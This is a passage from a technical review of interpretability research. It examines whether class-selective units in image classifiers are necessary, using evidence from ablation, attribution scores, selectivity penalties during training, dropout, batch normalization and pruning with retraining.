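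The finding about activity is harder to interpret, because setting a very active unit to zero changes the next layer's input a lot, whatever the unit detects. In AlexNet and VGG-16, removing groups that were active but not selective did little harm, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. But in MobileNetV2, removing highly active groups consistently did harm. Replacing their outputs with the mean would show how much of that harm came from setting them to zero.

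### When a network stops predicting a class

The most complete loss of a class comes from a small classifier of Mars rover photographs. Lundstrom and colleagues trained AlexNet to tell apart close-up rocks, distant landscapes, drill holes, the sun and other parts of the rover. They ranked the units in a fully connected layer by their average attribution to "drill hole" and set them to zero one by one, highest first. After 400 removals, the network recognised no drill holes at all, and its accuracy on the other four classes had not changed. The layer had 3,894 units that were ever active, so the 400 were about a tenth of them. (The whole test set had only 153 images, and probably fewer than 30 showed drill holes.)

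Without these units, the network could no longer label drill holes correctly by any tolerance, but it may still have had the information to do so. If removing the units lowered the drill-hole score by the same amount on every image, the network could mislabel every drill hole and leave all other labels unchanged, even though the score would still separate drill holes from other images as well as before.

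Choosing units by their attribution makes such a result more likely, because the selected units all tend to raise the score of the same class. Removing them lowers that score, and a lower score for one class can't reduce accuracy on the others. The usual check that other classes are intact is therefore less reassuring here than for groups chosen in other ways. Replacing the 400 units with their means would be a better test, because it would largely preserve their average effect on the score.

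The same problem was more extreme at the end of the experiment, when every unit in the layer was set to zero. The network then labelled every image a close-up rock, so its accuracy was 100% on close-up rocks and 0% on the other four classes.

A collapse into one class is especially misleading when experimenters keep the selected units and remove the rest. Melander and colleagues report that keeping only the feature maps for a class produced networks that could accurately classify only that class. But a network that labelled everything "black widow" would also score 100% on black widows and 0% on other classes. To rule this out, they would have to count how many pictures of other classes the network labelled "black widow". Bau and colleagues' test of the twenty ski-resort units avoids this problem because balanced accuracy penalises a network that labels every image a ski resort.

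Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *NeuCEPT*, also protected the selected units instead of removing them. Their method looks for the smallest set of units in a layer that contains all the layer's information about the output for a class. They tested it on LeNet, a small network that they trained to label digits as even or odd, and on a version of VG­G that they trained to tell animals from objects. They added random noise to the units, with less for the selected ones. Before scaling, the noise on unit i is

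δ_i × 2^(−γs_i),

where δ_i is a random number between 0 and 1, s_i is 1 for a selected unit and 0 for any other, and γ sets the strength of the protection. If γ is 3, for example, a selected unit receives an eighth of the noise it would otherwise get.

Vu and colleagues compared protecting the units their method had selected with protecting those scored highest by integrated gradients and three other attribution methods. In most tests, accuracy stayed higher when they protected their method's units. This is closer to a test of sufficiency than of necessity. If two units in a layer are exact duplicates, the smallest set with all the information includes only one of them, and removing that one would do no harm because the other remains.

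Vu and colleagues also found that the methods differed more clearly on single classes than on average, and they conclude that the methods select different units. But with only two classes, noise that biases a network towards one answer raises accuracy on one class and lowers it on the other. For example, a network that scores 75% on both even and odd digits has the same average as one that scores 100% on even digits and 50% on odd ones. Differences between the classes could therefore reflect this bias as well as the choice of units.

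### Units that become active only after others are removed

Keeping a small group of units and removing the rest can also give a false picture of what the intact network does. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, examined methods that look for the smallest group of units that preserves a network's output on one image. Other researchers had treated these units as critical to the output. But removing one unit can activate another. Suppose a ReLU unit receives an input of 2 − 3a, where a is the output of an earlier unit. When a is 1, the input is −1 and the ReLU unit outputs 0. Removing the earlier unit sets a to 0, so the ReLU unit outputs 2.

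As an extreme case, Khakzar and colleagues designed a method that deliberately removes active units and spares inactive ones. When they used it to keep 10% of the units in VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, about 69% of the kept units had been inactive in the intact network. An existing method learns how strongly to let each unit through. When it started with every unit fully on, only about 8% of the units it selected had been inactive at first. It did worse when it started from random settings.

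Under zero ablation, a unit that outputs zero on an image can't be necessary for that image's label, since removing it changes nothing. A group that preserves the output may therefore consist largely of units that had no part in producing it. Khakzar and colleagues instead recommend selecting units by gradient times activation or by integrated gradients from zero, both of which score inactive units at zero. They also generated images to produce the strongest response from the selected units alone. Images for units chosen by attribution showed recognisable features of the original picture, such as figs, while images for most of the groups that only preserved the output resembled noise.

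These generated images are good evidence that attribution followed the intact network's processing more closely. They don't show that the selected units were necessary, because Khakzar and colleagues didn't remove those units from an otherwise intact network. Inactive units can also serve as backups. If they become active when other units are removed and keep the label correct, the network didn't need the units they replaced.

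### Whether units with low scores are dispensable

Most of these studies focus on the units with the highest scores. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) instead removed the lowest-ranked rows of weight matrices in five language models, without retraining. Each row produces one output number. If a score is accurate, removing these rows should do little damage. The results may not carry over to image classifiers, but they show a weakness that tests of high-scoring units can miss.

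Eswar and colleagues measured damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between. They also checked whether each score ranked the rows consistently when computed from 8 texts and from 128. One of the scores was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B after they removed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows.

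| Score used to rank the rows | Perplexity after removal | Correlation between rankings from 8 and 128 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity | 139,874 | 0.994 |
| LRP | 830 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 0.965 |
| LRP and integrated gradients combined | 66 | 0.945 |

Average activity produced the most consistent ranking in the table but by far the worst choice of rows to remove. A consistent ranking therefore isn't evidence of an accurate one, since a method can make the same mistake every time. Removing rows harmed the model even with the best ranking. The model's average accuracy on eight standard tests was 39.2% with the combined score and about 28% with the scores that don't use attribution, which did no better than removing random rows.

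Eswar and colleagues argue that distribution shift doesn't explain the differences. They compare removing the lowest-ranked rows with removing equally many of the highest-ranked ones, so any general effect of removal should cancel out. This assumes that equal numbers of rows disturb the model equally, which may be false if highly ranked rows have larger outputs. The result for average activity answers the objection better, because removing the least active rows should disturb the model relatively little, but perplexity was more than 1,400 times as high as when the rows ranked lowest by integrated gradients were removed.

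Eswar and colleagues also tested the choice of rows separately from the choice of layers. They removed as many rows from each layer as a given score had selected, but picked them at random. For integrated gradients, this raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so the rows originally selected within each layer were indeed more dispensable than random ones. For LRP, perplexity fell from 830 to 459, so random rows were safer to remove than those selected by LRP. This suggests that LRP did better than average activity mainly because of the layers it selected.

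Eswar and colleagues state that they don't test necessity. Their experiment checks whether a model can do without a row that has a low score. Other rows might still be able to replace a row that has a high score.

### When scores and removals disagree

All these comparisons judge a score by how well it matches the effect of removal. By that standard, no attribution method can do better than ablation, and at best it can give the same answer with less computation. But different ablations can favor different scores. In Circuit A, where either unit is enough, gradient times activation correctly predicts the effect of removing one unit, while integrated gradients correctly predicts the effect of removing both. Experimenters who remove single units would therefore disagree with those who remove pairs about which score is better.

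The choice of replacement value also matters, as it did in Ghorbani and Zou's comparison of the Shapley value with conductance. A score may match one kind of ablation most closely only because the two share assumptions.

If ablation is distorted, we can't tell from a disagreement between ablation and attribution which measure is wrong. For example, a unit may have an attribution score near zero even though setting it to zero lowers accuracy on a class by 20 points. The score may be too low because the unit is saturated, or setting the unit to zero may have disrupted later layers. If accuracy drops by about 20 points whatever the replacement value, the score is probably wrong.

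Researchers can also test scores on networks whose workings they already know. Mozer and Smolensky could tell that one of their error measures gave misleading relevance scores because they knew which rule each hidden unit had learned. Nobody understands a large image classifier that well, and Dhamdhere and colleagues note that it is hard to distinguish strange behaviour in a model from a bad measure of importance. This is why they added the test with simple classifiers, which doesn't depend on ablation.

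A score and an accuracy drop can be combined in four ways, and each has several possible explanations.

| Attribution score | Drop in class accuracy | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The network relies on the units' information; removal lowers the class score on all images; or the score and the ablation both depend on an unrealistic zero |
| High | Small | Other units can replace them; the class leads by more than they contribute; or the score overestimates their effect |
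| Low | Large | The score misses saturated units; the units matter on only a few images; many small contributions add up; or the replacement value disrupts later layers |
| Low | Small | The network doesn't use the units for this class; each has a duplicate; or they mainly stop the network from giving other images this label |

A high score together with a large drop is the strongest evidence for necessity, but the two aren't always independent. For example, integrated gradients with a zero baseline and ablation to zero both make the unit that always outputs 5 look necessary. The drill-hole result has a similar limitation, because Lundstrom and colleagues used zero as both the baseline for the scores and the replacement value. Agreement between the score and the drop is stronger evidence if the drop persists when units are replaced with their mean instead of zero, and if balanced accuracy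 also falls.

When removing highly scored units lowers accuracy only slightly, redundancy is often the reason. In another experiment on the rover network, Lundstrom and colleagues removed the units with the highest overall ranking first, and accuracy held up for a while before it fell quickly. Accuracy also stayed high when they kept those units and removed nearly all the others. The top-ranked units were therefore close to sufficient for high accuracy, but the network could lose many of them before it failed.

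Blicharz and Grunwald found a clearer case in a BERT classifier that detects machine-written text. For text from five of the six generators, replacing the selected values with their averages did hardly more harm than replacing random ones. But inserting other values at the selected positions changed the classification of human-written text 10 to 16 times as often as inserting them at random positions. The selected values clearly influenced the result, although they weren't necessary for it.

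Averaging over a class can give a low score to a unit whose removal causes a large drop. In Inception-v3, Vu and colleagues found a unit that responds to some pictures of goldfish and not to others, apparently depending on whether they show a single fish or a shoal. It wasn't among the most active units for the class. Averaging could lower the score of a unit like this, but they identified it from its responses alone, so it may or may not be necessary.

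Small contributions can also add up. When Lundstrom and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked 95% of units from three layers of the rover network at once, accuracy on the training images fell from 91.6% to 56.7%. Most of those units had scores near zero, and removing any one of them alone would probably have made no difference.

A unit with a low score whose removal causes only a small drop can still belong to a group that the network needs. In Circuit A, each of the two units looks unimportant under both gradient times activation and single removal, but the circuit fails when both are removed. More single removals would repeat the error. Integrated gradients gives both units a positive score, which would give an experimenter a reason to try removing them together.

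## Evidence from retraining and from training against selective units

Ablation and attribution are applied to a trained network, so they can show at most that this network relies on certain units, not that a network must develop such units to learn the class. AlexNet may use its bed unit to recognise bedrooms only because training happened to produce one. Another way of training might have spread the same information over fifty units with no loss of accuracy. To test whether selective units are necessary for learning, researchers have to intervene in training, either by discouraging these units while the network learns or by removing units and retraining the network.

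### Training with a penalty on selectivity

*Selectivity considered harmful*, by Leavitt and Morcos, argues that single-unit ablation can't show whether networks need to learn selective units or benefit from having them, because it removes a unit from a network that trained with the unit in place. They add that ablation can also mislead about the trained network itself, because redundancy can hide a property that the network depends on.

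Their alternative is to control selectivity during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × average selectivity.

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss. The average selectivity is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. For example, with α = −1, a cross-entropy of 1.50 and an average selectivity of 0.35 give a loss of 1.85. Lowering the selectivity to 0.22 without changing the cross-entropy reduces the loss to 1.72.

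Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 and a network similar to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 copies at each setting and exempted the output layer because it has to be class-selective.

| Network | Average selectivity without the penalty | With the penalty | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
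| ResNet18 | 0.35 | 0.12 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.09 | none |
| ResNet20 | 0.22 | about 0.01 | −2 |
| VGG-16 type | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG-16 type | 0.35 | 0.03 | −1 |

A unit with a selectivity of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others, while one with a selectivity of 0.12 responds only 27% more strongly. These networks could therefore lose most of their selectivity with little or no drop in accuracy.

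Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in ResNet18 even at the smallest positive α, and accuracy fell from 51.6% to about 25% when α was 5. In ResNet20, the reward also left many units inactive on every image. Replacing ReLU with a function that keeps units active fixed this, but accuracy mostly didn't recover, so the inactive units probably don't explain most of the loss. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance.

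A network could satisfy the penalty and still have units that single out one class. If a unit outputs 10 on every bedroom and 9 on everything else, it identifies bedrooms perfectly, but its selectivity is only 0.05. Two checks suggest that this isn't the main reason selectivity fell. First, the penalty also lowered the share of a unit's top images that belong to one class, and adding a constant to the unit's output wouldn't change that share. Second, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of units, in case selectivity had shifted to them from single units, and found that these combinations also became less selective as the penalty grew.

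In the last two convolutional layers, however, the most selective combinations stayed about as selective as in ordinary networks, so the penalty may mainly have spread class information over more units there. Ablation studies also find the clearest class-specific losses in these layers. When Leavitt and Morcos penalised only the last three layers, ResNet20 lost accuracy, and ResNet18 gained less than half a point, and only under a mild penalty. Selectivity therefore seems less necessary in early layers than in late ones.

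This design can't show whether a particular unit is necessary to an existing network. The penalty acts on every convolutional unit at once and produces a different network, so a low-selectivity network that recognises bedrooms doesn't show whether AlexNet could do so without its bed unit. The reported accuracies also cover all classes together, which could hide a large drop in accuracy for one class. And a low index doesn't rule out specialised units. A snow detector responds to ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so it may have only modest selectivity for any one of them.

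The harm from raising selectivity may also depend on how researchers raise it. In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) placed a gate after the last convolutional layer. During some rounds of training, the gate lets through mainly the filters assigned to the image's true class. The network learns the assignments as it trains, and similar classes can share filters. The gate is not used at test time. On CIFAR-10, the average filter carried more information about its best-matched class than in an ordinary network (0.160 compared with 0.112), and accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 91.7% for the ordinary network. On ImageNet, accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 69.8% for the ordinary network, possibly because the layer has only 512 filters for 1,000 classes. So a network can have more specialised units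 in a late layer and perform about as well, which we could not have predicted from the results with the added loss term alone.

### Selective units in the first rounds of training

If networks can do without selective units, it is puzzling that ordinary training produces them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. During the first epoch, selectivity rose sharply in all four of the network's modules, which are successive groups of convolutional layers. Over the next few epochs it fell and settled at a lower level in the first three modules, but it stayed high in the last.

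Ranadive and colleagues progressively removed the units of one module at different points in training, starting with the most selective, and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. They rescaled accuracy to compare a barely trained network with a fully trained one. In the first and third modules, removing selective units did more damage in the early epochs than later. The trend was less clear in the second module. In the last module, removing selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training.

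They conclude that selective units matter more early in training, but this is true only compared with selective units later in training. In the first three modules, removing random units did more damage than removing selective ones at every epoch, so the selective units there mattered less than typical units even when they mattered most.

To test whether the early rise in selectivity helps the network learn, Ranadive and colleagues applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules at different times, with α set to −20.

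| When the penalty applied | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start, without a break | lower, and still lower after 60 epochs |
| From any point between epochs 1 and 5 onwards | about the same |
| During the first four epochs only | lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

The last row of the table counts against Ranadive and colleagues' description of the early selective units as critical to successful training. In that run, the network reached normal accuracy after the penalty had suppressed the early rise in selectivity. Lasting harm appeared only when the penalty covered both the first epoch and the rest of training. This resembles the redundancy in Circuit A, since selectivity in either period was enough to prevent lasting harm.

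The penalty may also have done harm in ways unrelated to selectivity. With α at −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, while guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives a cross-entropy of only about 6.9. Training from scratch would therefore strongly favour lowering selectivity over learning the classes. With α at −1, penalising selectivity from the start made little difference. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property would show how much of the harm comes from the loss of selective units.

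Ranadive and colleagues suggest that early layers become selective because the network initially behaves almost like a linear model, so later layers can use crude class signals from early layers directly. They found that activity in the first module closely resembled activity in the last module and the output layer during the first few epochs, and much less so afterwards. This fits their explanation but doesn't show that the later layers depended on those signals.

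### Dropout and batch normalization

Common training techniques meant to improve accuracy or speed up training also change how much a class depends on single units. Dropout turns off random units at each training step, so a useful signal is more likely to survive if it is copied to several units. Morcos and colleagues argue that training encourages only as many copies as are needed to withstand the dropout rate. At a rate of 30%, for example, a single copy is missing in 30% of steps, but four independent copies are all missing in less than 1%, so a fifth would add almost nothing. If an experimenter later removes 60% of the units at random, all four copies disappear 13% of the time.

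The experiments used fully connected networks that classify handwritten digits, trained with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Some networks learned the true labels and others learned randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Removing units did little harm until the fraction removed exceeded the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, the networks that had memorised shuffled labels soon lost accuracy, as the argument predicts. The networks trained on true labels were much more robust, and about equally so at all three rates. The results therefore support the argument for memorising networks but give it little support for ordinary classifiers.

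Zhou and colleagues examined the effect on single classes in AlexNet, which normally uses dropout only in its fully connected layers. When they also applied dropout to half the units in the fifth and last convolutional layer, removing any one of that layer's units reduced accuracy much less in the class it affected most. Removing single units from the fourth layer did more damage to the worst-affected class than before, which they describe as compensation. With this change, the network was two points less accurate overall. An experimenter who tested only the fifth layer might conclude that the network hardly depends on single units, although some of that dependence had moved to the fourth layer.

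With batch normalization, ablation caused smaller accuracy losses in the worst-affected class in all the convolutional layers that Zhou and colleagues compared, and overall accuracy was similar. Part of the difference may come from the value that replaced the unit's activation, because zeroing a unit's weights and bias doesn't set its output to zero when batch normalization follows.

Morcos and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the units' outputs directly. Their CIFAR-10 networks were much more robust to removing units when trained with batch normalization. The units in the batch-normalized networks were less selective but carried more information about the class overall, which suggests that each unit helped to distinguish several classes. Whether a class needs a particular unit therefore depends partly on the training method, even when the architecture and images are the same.

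### Recovery after removal

Retraining a network after ablation tests whether the remaining units can learn to do without the removed ones, which ablation alone does not test. Recovery after retraining doesn't show that the removed units had no function, just as a patient's recovery from a stroke doesn't show that the damaged tissue had none.

Meyes and colleagues reported such a recovery in VGG-19 with up to 80% of a layer's filters removed. They removed the filters in rounds, each time choosing a random quarter of the layer's filters, sometimes including ones already gone, and then retraining the network. Reaching 80% takes five or six rounds, so retraining could move functions to the surviving filters several times along the way. They also measured top-5 accuracy, which is more lenient than the share of images whose top-ranked label is correct.

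If recovery showed that the removed units had been unimportant, networks should recover better after losing unimportant filters than after losing random ones. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning*, tested this prediction in VGG-16. They removed either random filters or those that scored lowest on various measures of importance, then retrained the network. The table shows the network's accuracy after it lost half the filters in each pruned layer. In a second test, they retrained and tested the network on only 52 ImageNet classes.

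| Filters removed | Accuracy, 1,000 classes | Accuracy, 52 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.9% | 82.0% |
| Smallest weights | 59.3% | 82.3% |
| Lowest average activity | 57.0% | 81.6% |
| Smallest gradients | 54.3% | 79.3% |
| Smallest gradients on the 52 classes | not tested | 79.5% |

The intact network scored 69.9% on all 1,000 classes, and a network trained only on the 52 classes scored 87% on those. Removing filters at random worked about as well as choosing them by most of the importance scores, and slightly better than using a score designed to keep the filters that matter most to the 52 classes. Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to the network's plasticity, its ability to reorganise after damage. The network recovered to a similar extent whichever filters it lost, so its recovery is poor evidence about which filters it had been using.

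They also tested which layers have to change for accuracy to recover. Retraining only the fully connected layers brought accuracy to just 8%, compared with 66% for only the convolutional layers and 67% for the whole network. Without retraining, the surviving filters evidently didn't give the later layers enough usable information. Recovery here required the filters to learn new features, so it doesn't show that the network already contained spare copies of what it had lost.

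Another of their results bears on whether networks need extra units to learn. A VGG-16 built with half the usual number of filters and trained from scratch reached 61.9%. A full network that was trained, pruned to the same size and then retrained did better. Units that a finished network can replace may therefore have helped it learn, but the pruned network also had more training in total, which could account for some of its advantage.

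### Damage that retraining doesn't repair

Chen and colleagues found an exception to the general pattern of recovery, but their "neurons" are single weights. They ranked all the weights in LeNet, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 by absolute value, and measured each weight's importance by setting the weights to zero one at a time and recording the accuracy. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the most important tenth.

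If size and importance were unrelated, the two rankings would overlap by 10%. The 25% overlap means that large weights were more likely than average to be important, but size was a poor guide. The true relationship may be stronger, because noise pushes the overlap towards 10%. Removing one weight among millions barely changes accuracy, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that noise affects the importance ranking in the larger networks.

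They then divided the weights into ten equal bands by size, set one band to zero, held it there and retrained the other weights for 20 epochs. The networks recovered from the removal of any band except the one with the largest weights. Chen and colleagues summarise the lasting loss of accuracy from removing that band as 10–20%. But elsewhere they report a far larger loss, with both ResNets staying at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level for ten classes. When they divided the top band further, most of the lasting damage in the ResNets came from a narrow group around the top 0.1% of weights. The networks recovered almost fully after losing other groups in that band.

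Chen and colleagues suggest that removing the top 10% may leave the network with too little capacity to relearn the task, but that can't easily explain the effect of removing only about one weight in a thousand. A network that stays at chance may instead be unable to train at all, possibly because the ranking included the batch normalization scales, which are typically much larger than filter weights. These scales make up about 0.04% of the parameters in ResNet-18 and 0.1% in ResNet-50. Setting all of them to zero would make the output the same for every image, and retraining the other weights could not repair that. LeNet, which has no batch normalization in its usual form, stayed above chance. This is only a conjecture, since Chen and colleagues don't mention including the scales, but a list of the weights in the critical group would show whether they were included.

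Failure to recover is evidence about the retraining procedure used as well as the parts removed. A network that doesn't recover in 20 epochs might do so with a longer run, a different learning rate or new starting values for the surviving weights. The experiment also doesn't test whole units or single classes, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs.

### Recovery of single classes

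Overall accuracy can return almost to normal while some classes remain impaired. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 at each of several levels of pruning, gradually removing the smallest weights during training. They tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes had changed more or less than overall accuracy.

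| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes with a significantly different change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 |

The significance threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, so the 68 classes flagged with 30% of weights removed are weak evidence. The 170 flagged at 50% are much stronger evidence, although overall accuracy fell by less than one point. Some of these classes did better than average, but the losses were larger than the gains. Although the network had adapted to the missing weights throughout training, its remaining losses were concentrated in certain classes.

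Most of the recovery experiments would miss such losses because they report accuracy over many classes. A direct test would take units that ablation has already linked to one class, such as the twenty ski-resort units in VGG-16, and hold them at zero while retraining the rest of the network. It would then measure how well the network distinguishes ski resorts from other scenes. Retraining a second network without twenty random units of similar activity would show whether any remaining loss was specific to the ski-resort units. If the network recovered fully, it could learn the class without those units, even though it had relied on them before.
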